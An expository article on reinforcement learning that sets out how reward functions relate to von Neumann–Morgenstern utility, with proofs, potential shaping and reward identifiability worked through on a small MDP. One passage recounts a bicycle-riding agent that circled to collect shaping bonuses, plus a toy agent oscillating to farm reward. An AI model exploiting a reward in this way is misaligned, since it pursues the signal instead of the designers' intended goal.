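# Reward functions and utility functions: what preferences a reward can express and how far preferences fix it

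## Rewards, returns and preferences: the basic terms

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns from experience which actions to take. The designer writes the agent's goal as a reward function, which assigns a number to each step of the agent's experience, and the agent tries to maximize the expected sum of those numbers. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty in economics and philosophy, starts instead from a set of preferences and represents them with a utility function, which assigns one number to each whole outcome. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that any preferences obeying four axioms have a utility function whose expected value reproduces them, and that this function is unique up to scale and shift.

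Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, treats the search for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards as an instance of the maximum expected utility principle. A reward is assigned to a single step, whereas a utility is assigned to a whole outcome, so utility corresponds to the sum of the rewards along an entire course of events. Most of the difficulty in comparing the two frameworks comes from that sum. A person's preferences over whole outcomes may have a valid utility function that cannot be written as a sum of rewards for individual steps.

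### Markov decision processes

The standard model of a reinforcement learning task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, build it from six parts:

- a finite set of states;
- a finite set of actions;
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s;
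- a distribution μ over starting states;
- a reward function R(s, a, s′);
- a discount factor γ, which shrinks rewards that come later.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Similarly, a Markov reward depends only on the latest transition (s, a, s′). A reward that a robot gets for opening a door only if it knocked first is not Markov, unless the state records the knock. A policy π is a rule for acting, and π(a | s) is the probability of choosing action a in state s.

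A small MDP illustrates these terms. The agent starts in state S and has two actions. "Short" leads straight to End with a reward of 5. "Long" leads to a middle state M with a reward of 0, and from M the only action leads to End with a reward of 11 or 0, each with probability 1/2. There is no discounting (γ = 1). End is terminal, so the agent stays there and every later reward is zero.

The function R(s, a, s′) assigns a single number to each transition, but the step from M to End gives a reward of either 11 or 0. Strictly, the example therefore needs two End states, one for each reward, and the name End covers both. In Murphy's textbook, the environment instead draws the reward at random and R records its average, here 5.5. The average is enough to compute expected returns, but it doesn't distinguish the lucky ending from the unlucky one, a distinction that matters to anyone who cares about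 risk.

### Returns and expected returns

A trajectory ξ is a complete sequence of states and actions from a starting state, (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, s₂, …). A fragment ζ is a finite piece of a trajectory, of any length, including the empty one. The return of a fragment with n transitions is the discounted sum of its rewards:

G(ζ) = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + γⁿ⁻¹R(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁, sₙ)

The return of a trajectory is the same sum continued to the trajectory's end, or forever if it has no end. The empty fragment has a return of zero. Adding a transition x to the front of a fragment ζ gives a return of R(x) + γG(ζ), so the new reward counts in full and each later reward is multiplied by one more factor of γ. This recursion distinguishes a return from an arbitrary score for a whole trajectory.

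Murphy gives two reasons for discounting. If γ is below 1 and rewards are bounded, the return stays finite even if the interaction never ends. Discounting also gives early rewards more weight than late ones. At γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. Skalse and colleagues require γ to be less than 1. The small example doesn't need this restriction because it ends after at most two steps.

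A policy does not settle which trajectory will happen, only how probable each one is. To find the probability of a trajectory, one multiplies the chances along the way:

Pr(ξ | π) = μ(s₀) · π(a₀ | s₀) · P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | s₁) · P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · …

The expected return J(π) is the average of G(ξ) under these probabilities. Ranking all policies by J gives the policy order, and a policy at the top is optimal. The example has three trajectories. Let q be the probability that a policy chooses "long" in S.

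| Trajectory | Path | Return | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | S, End | 5 | 1 − q |
| Lucky | S, M, End | 11 | q/2 |
| Unlucky | S, M, End | 0 | q/2 |

Always going short has an expected return of 5. Always going long has an expected return of ½ × 11 + ½ × 0 = 5.5. A policy that goes long with probability q has J = 5(1 − q) + 5.5q = 5 + q/2, so policies rank higher as q increases, and always going long is optimal. With γ = 0.9, the expected reward after M would be discounted to 4.95 and always going short would be optimal; the routes tie at γ = 10/11. The discount factor is therefore part of the goal, just as the rewards are.

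There is a second way to compute J, which sorts the sum by state and action instead of by trajectory. The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted expected number of times that the policy uses each state-action pair:

d(s, a) = Σₖ γᵏ Pr(sₖ = s, aₖ = a | π)

Let R(s, a) be the reward for taking a in s, averaged over the possible next states. The expected reward at step k is then the sum, over all pairs, of the probability of being at that pair times R(s, a). Multiplying by γᵏ, adding up over the steps and collecting the terms that belong to the same pair gives

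J(π) = Σ d(s, a) R(s, a)

where the sum runs over all state-action pairs. In the example the occupancies are 1 − q for "short" in S, q for "long" in S and q for the single action in M. (End drops out, since its rewards are zero.) Multiplying by the average rewards 5, 0 and 5.5 gives 5 + q/2 again.

The formula depends on the policy only through d, so two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same expected return under every Markov reward, however different their trajectories. The formula is also linear in d, so if the agent tosses a fair coin at the start to choose which of two policies to follow throughout, its occupancy measure is the average of theirs, and so is its expected return.

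### Preferences over trajectories, lotteries and policies

The phrase "the preferences behind a reward" is ambiguous, because a person may compare trajectories, lotteries or policies. Ranking the three trajectories in the example by return puts lucky first, then short, then unlucky. This ranking involves no probabilities, and by itself it does not determine which action to take in S.

A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, which here are trajectories. Suppose two people both rank lucky above short and short above unlucky. The first values these trajectories at 11, 5 and 0, and the second at 6, 5 and 0. An even chance of lucky or unlucky is worth 5.5 to the first person, who prefers it to short for certain, but only 3 to the second, who prefers short. They choose differently despite ranking the trajectories identically, because a ranking leaves out how much better one outcome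 is than another. Preferences over lotteries include this information. The first person is indifferent between short for certain and a lottery with a 5/11 chance of lucky and a 6/11 chance of unlucky. For the second person to be indifferent, the chance of lucky would have to be 5/6.

Each policy produces a lottery. Always going short produces the short trajectory for certain, and always going long produces the even gamble. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) compares policies by the distributions over finite histories that they produce. For a task without end, it counts one policy as at least as good as another if the first policy's distribution is at least as good from some length onward. Preferences over lotteries therefore determine preferences over policies. The reverse is not true, because the environment makes most lotteries impossible to produce.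 In the example, no policy reaches the lucky ending with a probability above 1/2, so no choice between policies could reveal how a person feels about a 90 percent chance of it.

Swapping the two final rewards shows the loss of information. The ending that had a reward of 11 now has 0, and the other has 11. Every policy keeps the same expected return, so the policy order doesn't change, but the ranking of the two long trajectories is reversed. Giving both endings a reward of 5.5 would also preserve the policy order, but it would make the two endings equally good.

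Designers sometimes want only to divide policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones, without ordering them any further. Abel and Herrmann (2025) include this among their kinds of task in *Reward*, a lecture for a reinforcement learning course. One such task is "Reach the goal in under ten steps on average", which treats a policy that averages nine steps the same as one that averages four.

### The reward hypothesis

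The reward hypothesis, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton put forward in 2004, holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" is well thought of as an attempt to maximize "the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal". The signal is the reward, and "scalar" means that it is a single number rather than a list of numbers for several aims.

Bowling and colleagues attribute the idea to Sutton, while Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, credit both Sutton and Michael Littman, another reinforcement learning researcher. The lecture slides in McGill University's *On Tasks and Rewards* (2022) link to a web page by Sutton and an online lecture by Littman. The idea does not require reward to be pleasant. Taha, in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, a report on a 2023 discussion between Sutton and the philosopher Julia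 Haas, gives the example of an athlete who endures painful training for a later goal.

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, regard the reward hypothesis as a device for organizing thought about goals, much as the expected utility hypothesis was before it. They object that the field has come to presuppose it even though scalar rewards have limits. A reward function cannot express goals that are sensitive to risk, or values that cannot be compared, as some philosophers think happiness and justice cannot. They want researchers to know what they give up by writing a goal as a reward, and to stay open to other ways of expressing goals. Bowling and colleagues point out that if the hypothesis is true, solving reinforcement learning would be sufficient for building AI, given John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability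 to achieve goals. They distinguish it from the later "reward is enough" hypothesis of 2021, the hypothesis that the abilities that make up intelligence can be understood as serving the maximization of reward. Sutton's reward hypothesis concerns what goals are, and it could be true even if reward were a poor way to produce intelligence.

The reward hypothesis as stated is too loose to prove or refute, because "goals" and "well thought of" could each mean several things. Bowling and colleagues define a goal as a preference relation over lotteries of finite histories, and "well thought of" as meaning that some reward function, with some discounting, ranks policies exactly as the goal does. These definitions turn the hypothesis into a mathematical question, which they answer by listing the conditions that preferences must meet for such a reward function to exist.

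### Existence and uniqueness

The question of existence is whether any reward represents a given set of preferences, and the reward hypothesis is an optimistic answer to it. In the example, a designer who wants the agent to go short can achieve this by raising the reward for "short" from 5 to 6. But suppose the designer wants the agent to toss a fair coin in S, perhaps out of fairness to two people who each gain from a different route, and strictly prefers the coin to either route for certain. For any rewards, the expected return is a(1 − q) + bq, where q is the probability of going long, a is the return of going short and b is the expected return of going long. This is a straight line in q, so either its highest point is at one end or it is flat and every policy ties. No reward therefore makes q = 1/2 the single best choice.

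The question of uniqueness is how many different rewards represent the same preferences. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) argue that a reward of "7" means nothing on its own. They say the number gets its meaning from the preferences it helps to represent, and two reward functions that represent the same preferences mean the same thing. Doubling every reward in the example turns 5 and 5.5 into 10 and 11 and changes no comparison. Skalse and colleagues study uniqueness because it matters in practice. A program that tries to learn a person's reward function from data cannot distinguish between two rewards that would have produced the same data, even with unlimited data. They add that this is often harmless, since all the candidates may lead to the same result in use.

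How many rewards remain possible depends on which preferences are held fixed. Knowing only which policy is optimal leaves many. Abel and Herrmann point out that every policy is optimal when all rewards are zero, so observing an agent's behavior can never rule out the zero reward. The full policy order is more informative and excludes the zero reward if any policy is strictly better than another. It still permits swapping the 11 and the 0, which a ranking of trajectories does not.

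Preferences over fragments further restrict which rewards fit. If the reward for the step from S to M rises from 0 to 4 and both final rewards fall by 4, to 7 and −4, the three complete trajectories still have returns of 5, 11 and 0, and no preference over them or their lotteries changes. But the return of the fragment that stops at M rises from 0, the same as the empty fragment's, to 4. Bowling and colleagues work with preferences over all finite histories, including unfinished ones. This is why their theorem can answer both questions at once and leave only the reward's scale open when a Markov reward exists for such preferences.

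## Why a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is fixed up to scale and shift

Von Neumann and Morgenstern started from preferences over lotteries and deduced the ranking of outcomes from them, since getting an outcome for certain is itself a lottery. HET Website's *The von Neumann-Morgenstern* calls this starting point their great insight. Preferences over lotteries show how much better one outcome is than another, which a ranking of outcomes alone does not.

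In the axioms, A ≿ B means that lottery A is at least as good as lottery B, A ≻ B means that A is strictly better, and A ∼ B means that the two are equally good. The mixture pA + (1 − p)C gives lottery A with probability p and lottery C otherwise.

### The four axioms

Completeness requires A ≿ B or B ≿ A for every pair of lotteries. Indifference satisfies this requirement, as in Bowling and colleagues' example of someone equally satisfied with an apple and a banana, but being unable to compare the options does not. Suppose a person cannot rank the short route against the long gamble, and still cannot after the reward for "short" rises from 5 to 5.1. Someone who had been indifferent and likes larger rewards would now choose short, so this person was not indifferent and their preferences are incomplete.

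Transitivity requires A ≿ C whenever A ≿ B and B ≿ C. A person violates it by preferring an apple to a banana, a banana to chocolate and chocolate to an apple. If they start with the apple, they would pay a cent to swap it for chocolate, another cent to swap the chocolate for a banana, and a third to get the apple back. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, uses such "money pumps" to justify the axiom.

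Under Independence, A ≿ B holds exactly when

pA + (1 − p)C ≿ pB + (1 − p)C

for every lottery C and every p strictly between 0 and 1. Mixing two lotteries with the same third one must not change their ranking. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, defend this by imagining a coin that has already landed but is still covered. If it landed heads, the person gets C either way, so the choice matters only if it landed tails, and then it is a choice between A and B.

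In the small MDP, someone might prefer short for certain to an even chance of lucky or unlucky, but prefer a 5 percent chance of lucky to a 10 percent chance of short, with unlucky otherwise in both cases. These preferences would violate Independence. The second pair of options is the first pair with a 90 percent chance of unlucky mixed into both, so Independence requires someone who prefers short in the first pair to prefer the 10 percent chance of short in the second. Li describes Independence as often the most controversial of the axioms, because evidence such as the Allais paradox suggests that people's preferences can violate it.

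Continuity requires that if A ≿ B ≿ C, then pA + (1 − p)C ∼ B for some p between 0 and 1. Suppose the unlucky ending destroys the robot, and its owner rejects any gamble that might end there, however small the chance. At p = 1 the mixture of lucky and unlucky is simply lucky, which the owner prefers to short, but at any smaller p, even 0.999999, the mixture is worse than short. No p makes the owner indifferent, so continuity fails, as it does whenever one aim has absolute priority over another.

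Continuity comes in several versions. The Archimedean version requires that, whenever A ≻ B ≻ C, some mixture of A and C is strictly better than B and another is strictly worse. *The Continuity Postulate in Economic Theory* (2021) shows that, given the other three axioms, this version and two others all lead to the same expected-utility representation.

### The theorem and the construction of u

The theorem has an existence part and a uniqueness part. Preferences over lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u on outcomes such that

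A ≿ B exactly when Σ A(x)u(x) ≥ Σ B(x)u(x)

where A(x) is the probability that lottery A gives outcome x, and each sum is a lottery's expected utility. Another function u′ represents the same preferences in this way exactly when u′ = au + b for some a greater than 0 and some b. This is a positive affine transformation: a changes the scale and b shifts every value by the same amount.

Anyone who ranks lotteries by expected utility obeys the axioms. Any two numbers are comparable, and "at least as large as" is transitive. Mixing C into both A and B multiplies their expected utilities by p and adds the same amount to each, so their order stays the same. As p goes from 0 to 1, the expected utility of pA + (1 − p)C changes continuously from C's value to A's, so it equals B's, which lies between them, for some p.

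Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh use four abstract outcomes to illustrate how to construct a utility function from the axioms. The three trajectories of the small MDP work just as well. The best outcome, lucky, gets a utility of 1 and the worst, unlucky, gets 0. Let L(p) be the gamble that yields lucky with probability p and unlucky otherwise.

A higher chance of lucky makes this gamble strictly better. By Independence, L(p) ≻ unlucky for every p above 0. If q is smaller than p, then L(q) is the same as playing L(p) with probability q/p and taking unlucky otherwise. That replaces part of L(p) with something worse, so L(p) ≻ L(q).

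By continuity, there is a probability p at which L(p) ∼ short. It is unique because L(p) gets strictly better as p rises. This break-even probability is the utility of short. With more outcomes, each one gets its utility the same way, by comparison with gambles between the best and the worst.

It remains to show that these numbers rank every lottery correctly. Take a person whose break-even probability is 5/11, and a lottery with a 20 percent chance of lucky, a 50 percent chance of short and a 30 percent chance of unlucky. By Independence, the person can replace short with the equally good gamble L(5/11) without making the lottery better or worse. Only lucky and unlucky now remain, and the total chance of lucky is

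0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 5/11 + 0.3 × 0 = 47/110

or about 0.43. This is also the lottery's expected utility. The same replacement turns any lottery into a gamble between lucky and unlucky, in which the chance of lucky equals the original lottery's expected utility. Since a higher chance of lucky is better, the lottery with the higher expected utility is the better one.

The person in this calculation has utilities of 1, 5/11 and 0. Multiplying them by 11 gives 11, 5 and 0, the returns of the three trajectories, so the returns are a valid utility function for this person. Someone who breaks even at 0.6 has utilities of 1, 0.6 and 0, which become 11, 6.6 and 0 on the same scale. No scale and shift can turn these into 11, 5 and 0, because fixing the two ends at 11 and 0 also fixes the middle value at 6.6. The even gamble has a utility of 0.5 for both people, which is above 5/11 and below 0.6, so the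 first person goes long and the second goes short. Both obey all four axioms, which do not require utility to be proportional to return.

### The proof of uniqueness

The construction set the utility of the best outcome to 1 and the worst to 0, but any two numbers would have worked as long as the best outcome got the larger one. Uniqueness means that once these two numbers are chosen, the preferences fix the utility of every other outcome.

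Suppose that u and u′ both represent the same preferences by their expected values. Write B for the best outcome and W for the worst, with B ≻ W, and let p be the break-even probability of some outcome x. Since x is exactly as good as the gamble, its utility equals the gamble's expected utility:

u(x) = p·u(B) + (1 − p)·u(W)

Solving for p gives

p = (u(x) − u(W)) / (u(B) − u(W))

The break-even probability is a fact about the person's preferences, so u′ must give the same p:

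(u′(x) − u′(W)) / (u′(B) − u′(W)) = (u(x) − u(W)) / (u(B) − u(W))

Solving for u′(x) gives u′(x) = a·u(x) + b, where

a = (u′(B) − u′(W)) / (u(B) − u(W)) and b = u′(W) − a·u(W)

Both differences in a are positive because B is better than W, so a is positive. Neither a nor b depends on x, so the same scale and shift work for every outcome. If all outcomes are equally good, both functions are constant and differ only by a shift. Conversely, replacing u with au + b changes every lottery's expected utility from E to aE + b, so the ranking of lotteries stays the same.

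For example, tripling 11, 5 and 0 and subtracting 1 gives 32, 14 and −1. The break-even probability is then (14 + 1)/(32 + 1) = 15/33, which is still 5/11. Li's paper makes an arithmetic error in a similar example. It gives a vacation in Paris a utility of 1, Rome 0.7 and a remote village 0, then multiplies by 4 and adds 1. The results should be 5, 3.8 and 1, which keep the break-even probability at 0.7, but the paper prints 3.5 for Rome, which would lower it to 0.625.

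### Machine-checked proofs

Li's main contribution is a proof of the theorem in the proof assistant Lean 4, which checks every step of a mathematical argument. The existence proof uses the best-or-worst construction, and the uniqueness proof equates break-even probabilities in the two representations.

The Continuity axiom as Li prints it contains a mistake. It requires that whenever A ≿ B ≿ C and A ≻ C, some mixture of A and C is strictly better than B. If B is A itself, some mixture of A with the worse lottery C must be strictly better than A, but Independence implies that every such mixture is worse. Only a person who is indifferent between all outcomes can satisfy both axioms, so the existence result as printed covers only that trivial case. Requiring B to lie strictly between A and C repairs the axiom. The uniqueness argument is unaffected because it starts from two utility functions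 and never uses Continuity.

An earlier machine-checked proof, Parsert and Kaliszyk's *Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem* (2018), avoids the problem. It uses another proof assistant, Isabelle/HOL, and states Continuity in the break-even form. For finitely many outcomes, it proves that preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if an expected utility function exists, and that each break-even probability is unique when the best outcome is strictly better than the worst. It also proves that multiplying a utility function by a positive number preserves the preferences it represents, but not that scale and shift are the only changes allowed.

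### Ordinal and cardinal utility

A utility function is ordinal if only the order of its values is meaningful, and cardinal if the relative sizes of the differences between its values are meaningful too. If a ranking covers only outcomes and not lotteries, any strictly increasing transformation of u represents it as well as u does. For example, the numbers 11, 5 and 0 represent the order lucky, short, unlucky, and so do their square roots and their squares. Preferences over lotteries can distinguish these functions, because their expected values can rank the same lotteries differently.

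| Utility function | Lucky | Short | Unlucky | Break-even probability | Choice in S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 11 | 5 | 0 | 0.45 | Long |
| 3u − 1 | 32 | 14 | −1 | 0.45 | Long |
| √u | 3.32 | 2.24 | 0 | 0.67 | Short |
| u² | 121 | 25 | 0 | 0.21 | Long |

Taking square roots of the utilities reverses the choice in S. Squaring them preserves that choice but changes others. Suppose a person can either take short for certain or accept a gamble with a 30 percent chance of lucky and a 70 percent chance of unlucky. With utility u, short is worth 5 and the gamble 3.3, so the person takes short. With utility u², short is worth 25 and the gamble 36.3, so the person gambles.

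The break-even probability is the difference in value between *short* and *unlucky*, divided by the difference between *lucky* and *unlucky*. A transformation that keeps the preferences over lotteries must keep this fraction the same for every outcome, so the new values must lie on a straight line when plotted against the old ones. This restricts the transformation only when at least three outcomes differ in value, since a straight line passes through any two points.

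The restriction applies to the utilities of outcomes, which must rank lotteries correctly when averaged. Cubing each lottery's expected utility would also preserve the ranking, but the cubed values would no longer be expected utilities. For example, the long gamble would have a value of 5.5³, about 166, while the average of the cubed utilities of its two endings is 665.5. Li's remark that utility is an ordinal concept is correct only if one gives up the expected utility form.

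Scaling and shifting preserve ratios of utility differences, because the shift b cancels in each difference and the scale a cancels in the ratio:

(u′(A) − u′(B)) / (u′(C) − u′(D)) = (u(A) − u(B)) / (u(C) − u(D))

With utilities of 11, 5 and 0 for lucky, short and unlucky, the difference between lucky and short is 6/5 of the difference between short and unlucky. With utilities of 32, 14 and −1, the differences are 18 and 15, so the ratio is still 6/5. The ratio of lucky's utility to short's changes from 2.2 to about 2.3, so it is meaningless to call lucky 2.2 times as good as short. Whether a ratio of differences also measures something beyond choice, such as how strongly a person feels, is a separate question.

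If outcomes have several components, such as income and leisure, and the utility of an outcome is the sum of the utilities of its components, then trade-offs between components can fix a cardinal scale without lotteries. According to *A Kernel-Clean Lean Mechanization of Classical Lottery in Action* (Li, Tsetlin and Wang, 2026), such utilities are unique up to one common scale and a separate shift for each component.

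### Utility differences written as indifferences

"A is better than B by as much as C is better than D" seems to require numbers, but Bowling and colleagues show how to state it with preferences alone. In terms of utilities, the claim is

u(A) − u(B) = u(C) − u(D)

Moving the negative terms across and halving both sides gives

½u(A) + ½u(D) = ½u(B) + ½u(C)

Each side is now the expected utility of a half-half mixture, so the claim amounts to an indifference:

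½A + ½D ∼ ½B + ½C

Moving from the mixture on the right to the one on the left replaces B with A, a gain, and C with D, a loss. The person is indifferent exactly when the gain and the loss cancel.

In the small MDP, let A be lucky, let B and C both be short, and let D be unlucky. The mixture on the right is then short for certain, and the one on the left is the long gamble. A person who prefers the long gamble therefore gains more by going from short to lucky than by going from unlucky to short. The person who breaks even at 0.6 prefers short, so that person gains more by going from unlucky to short.

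The method extends to unequal differences. If A is better than B by α times as much as C is better than D, with α above 0, the same algebra gives

1/(1 + α) A + α/(1 + α) D ∼ 1/(1 + α) B + α/(1 + α) C

For utilities of 11, 5 and 0, α is 6/5 and the weights are 5/11 and 6/11. The formula then reduces to an indifference between short for certain and a lottery with a 5/11 chance of lucky and a 6/11 chance of unlucky. This is the same comparison that fixed the utility of short.

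## How one utility function corresponds to a family of reward functions

The return G can serve as a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function over complete trajectories, so preferences over lotteries determine it up to scale and shift. But a designer specifies rewards, and many reward functions add up to the same return, so one utility function corresponds to a large family of reward functions.

### Potential shaping

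Designers often add extra rewards to help an agent learn faster, but this practice, called reward shaping, can accidentally change the goal. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), describe a 1998 experiment in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle toward a goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point. Klassen's simplified version has a row of positions, with a reward of −1 for each move and 100 for reaching the goal. Adding a bonus of 3 for each move toward the goal makes a step forward worth 2 and a step back worth −1, so an agent can go back and forth forever, gaining 1 per round trip.

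Subtracting 3 for each step back fixes the problem, because a round trip then costs 2, as it did without the bonus. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, put this remedy in general form. They give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and add the difference in potential to the reward of each transition:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

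Ng and his coauthors proved that this transformation, called potential shaping, preserves the optimal policy for any choice of Φ. They presented it as an addition to the positive linear transformation familiar from utility theory.

To see why it works, take a fragment that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ and add up the shaping terms, discounting each one in the same way as the reward it accompanies:

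[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)]

The first bracket contains γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so the two cancel. The same happens at every state in between, and only the two ends remain:

G′(ζ) = G(ζ) + γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If the trajectory never ends and γ is below 1, the factor γⁿ shrinks toward zero. Φ(sₙ) stays bounded because there are finitely many states, so the middle term vanishes. If the trajectory reaches a terminal state, the term vanishes as long as terminal states have a potential of zero, which Skalse and colleagues make part of the definition. In both cases, a complete trajectory ξ that starts in s₀ has the return

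G′(ξ) = G(ξ) − Φ(s₀)

Shaping therefore changes the return of a complete trajectory only by the potential of its starting state, which the agent's later actions cannot affect.

The condition on terminal states is necessary. In the small MDP, giving the lucky End state a potential of 6 and every other state a potential of 0 would add 6 to the lucky trajectory alone, and so change the goal. Without discounting, Klassen also requires that every policy eventually reach the terminal state, because γⁿ no longer shrinks.

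Now let Φ(M) = 3 and Φ(S) = Φ(End) = 0 in the small MDP, with γ = 1 as before.

| Transition | Old reward | Shaping term | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| S to End ("short") | 5 | 0 − 0 | 5 |
| S to M ("long") | 0 | 3 − 0 | 3 |
| M to End, lucky | 11 | 0 − 3 | 8 |
| M to End, unlucky | 0 | 0 − 3 | −3 |

The returns are still 5 for short, 3 + 8 = 11 for lucky and 3 − 3 = 0 for unlucky. The agent receives 3 on arriving in M and 3 less than before on leaving.

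A well-chosen potential can make learning much easier. Klassen suggests approximating the optimal value function, which gives the highest expected return available from each state. In the small MDP, this function is 5.5 at both S and M, and 0 at End. Shaping with these values turns the reward for "short" into 5 − 5.5 = −0.5 and the reward for "long" into 0 + 5.5 − 5.5 = 0. The better action, "long", now has the higher immediate reward, so the agent can choose correctly without looking ahead. The final rewards become 5.5 and −5.5, which average zero.

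The new numbers −0.5 and 0 are the advantages of the two actions, meaning how much each one gains or loses compared with following the optimal policy. *On Reward-Balancing Methods for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves in general that using a policy's value function in this way turns the reward function into that policy's advantage function. The paper treats all rewards connected by such transformations as one equivalence class, and these classes divide the space of reward functions into flat, non-overlapping pieces.

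*Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) represents Φ with a neural network and adjusts the network to find an equivalent reward function that is easier for people to interpret.

### What lotteries over trajectories leave open

Potential shaping produces many rewards with the same return, apart from a shift. Skalse and colleagues determined exactly how many rewards fit a given set of preferences over lotteries. Their Theorem 3.12 concerns a person who ranks all lotteries over the possible trajectories from the initial states by expected return. These preferences determine the reward function up to three kinds of change:

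- multiplying all rewards by the same positive number;
- potential shaping with the same potential k at every initial state;
- changing the rewards of unreachable transitions in any way.

The first two produce the a and b of the utility theorem. Multiplying every reward by a multiplies every return by a. Shaping the result with a potential of −b at every initial state then adds b to every return. For example, to triple returns of 11, 5 and 0 and subtract 1 from each, the designer triples the rewards and then shapes them with Φ(S) = 1 and Φ(M) = 0. The reward for "short" becomes 14, the reward for "long" becomes −1, and the final rewards become 33 and 0, so the returns are 32, 14 and −1.

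The potentials of the other states affect neither a nor b. Choosing Φ(M) = 3 instead would raise the reward for "long" to 2 and lower the final rewards to 30 and −3, but leave the returns unchanged. Someone who knew the exact return of every trajectory could not tell which of these reward functions produced those returns, but comparisons that include the fragment stopping at M would distinguish them.

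Unreachable transitions affect neither a nor b because they never occur. The function R(s, a, s′) has a value for every combination of its three arguments, including ("S", "short", "M"), even though "short" never leads to M. A designer could set this value to 1,000 without affecting any trajectory.

It is easy to check that the three changes preserve the preferences, but harder to show that no others do. By the uniqueness theorem for utility, two reward functions that represent the same preferences must have returns related by G′ = aG + b. (Skalse and colleagues note that the theorem also holds for infinitely many outcomes, which they need because an MDP can have infinitely many trajectories.) After scaling R by a, the returns differ only by a constant, so G′ = G − k for every possible trajectory from an initial state. It remains to recover a potential function from the two rewards.

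Take any reachable state s. Let ζ be a fragment of n transitions that leads from an initial state to s, and let ξ be any possible continuation from s. The whole trajectory has a return of G(ζ) + γⁿG(ξ) under the first reward function and k less under the second. Rearranging gives

G(ξ) − G′(ξ) = [k − G(ζ) + G′(ζ)] / γⁿ

The right side depends on how the agent got to s but not on what happens afterward, so the difference on the left must be the same for every continuation from s. We call this difference Φ(s). If s is an initial state, ζ can be the empty fragment, so Φ(s) = k.

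It remains to compare single rewards. If a transition from s to s′ comes before a continuation ξ′, its reward is the return of the whole continuation minus γ times the return of the rest. Applying this to the second reward function gives

R′(s, a, s′) = [G(ξ) − Φ(s)] − γ[G(ξ′) − Φ(s′)] = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is the formula for potential shaping, so every reachable transition must follow it. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a version for a single starting state s, in which two reward functions give every trajectory from s returns that differ by the same constant exactly when the reward functions are related by potential shaping, and that constant is −Φ(s).

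The small MDP has four rewards: one for "short", one for "long" and two final ones. The scale, the potential of S and the potential of M can each vary freely without changing the preferences, which leaves one degree of freedom. The remaining number is the break-even probability between short and the gamble on lucky or unlucky, 5/11. Any four rewards for which lucky is better than unlucky and the break-even probability is 5/11 represent the same preferences over lotteries.

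### Adding a constant to every step

Unlike the shift b, adding the same number to every reward often changes which behavior is preferred. In the small MDP, suppose we subtract 1 from the reward for every step. "Short" takes one step, so its return falls from 5 to 4. The long route takes two, so its possible returns fall from 11 and 0 to 9 and −2. Its expected return falls from 5.5 to 3.5, which makes always going short optimal.

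The utility theorem allows adding the same constant to every outcome's utility, but the step cost changes the return of the short trajectory by −1 and the returns of the long ones by −2. The break-even probability rises from 5/11 to (4 + 2)/(9 + 2) = 6/11, so the preferences over lotteries have changed. Adding c to each step makes the expected returns 5 + c for the short trajectory and 5.5 + 2c for the long ones, so the short trajectory is better whenever c is below −0.5.

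A step cost would not change the ranking of trajectories if they all had the same length. If "short" led through a waiting state and so also took two steps, its return would fall to 3, and "long" would still be better with a return of 3.5.

A constant is also harmless if the task continues forever and γ is below 1. Each trajectory then gains

c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ)

which is the same for all of them. This is a special case of potential shaping. If every state has the potential −c/(1 − γ), the shaping term is

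γ · [−c/(1 − γ)] + c/(1 − γ) = c

for every transition. Skalse and colleagues point out that this works in a discounted MDP without terminal states. If there is a terminal state, its potential must be zero, so the potential cannot be constant everywhere. A trajectory that ends after n steps gains only c(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ), which depends on n.

Discounting alone therefore doesn't prevent the constant from changing which option has the higher expected return. With γ = 0.99, the expected return is 5.445 for going long and 5 for going short. Adding −1 to the reward for each step before End lowers these to 3.455 and 4, which reverses the order. Adding −1 for every later step in End as well lowers both original returns by 100, to −94.555 and −95, so going long still has the higher return.

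*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) treats adding a constant to every reward as potential shaping for every discount factor. The paper's model has no special rule for terminal states, but it allows γ = 1, and the claim is wrong in that case. When γ = 1, a transition from a state back to itself has a shaping term of Φ(s) − Φ(s) = 0, so no potential can add a nonzero constant to every reward.

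### Comparing policies only

If we compare only policies, which produce few of the possible lotteries, more reward functions are equivalent. The expected return J is still unique up to scale and shift, but it no longer determines the returns of individual trajectories.

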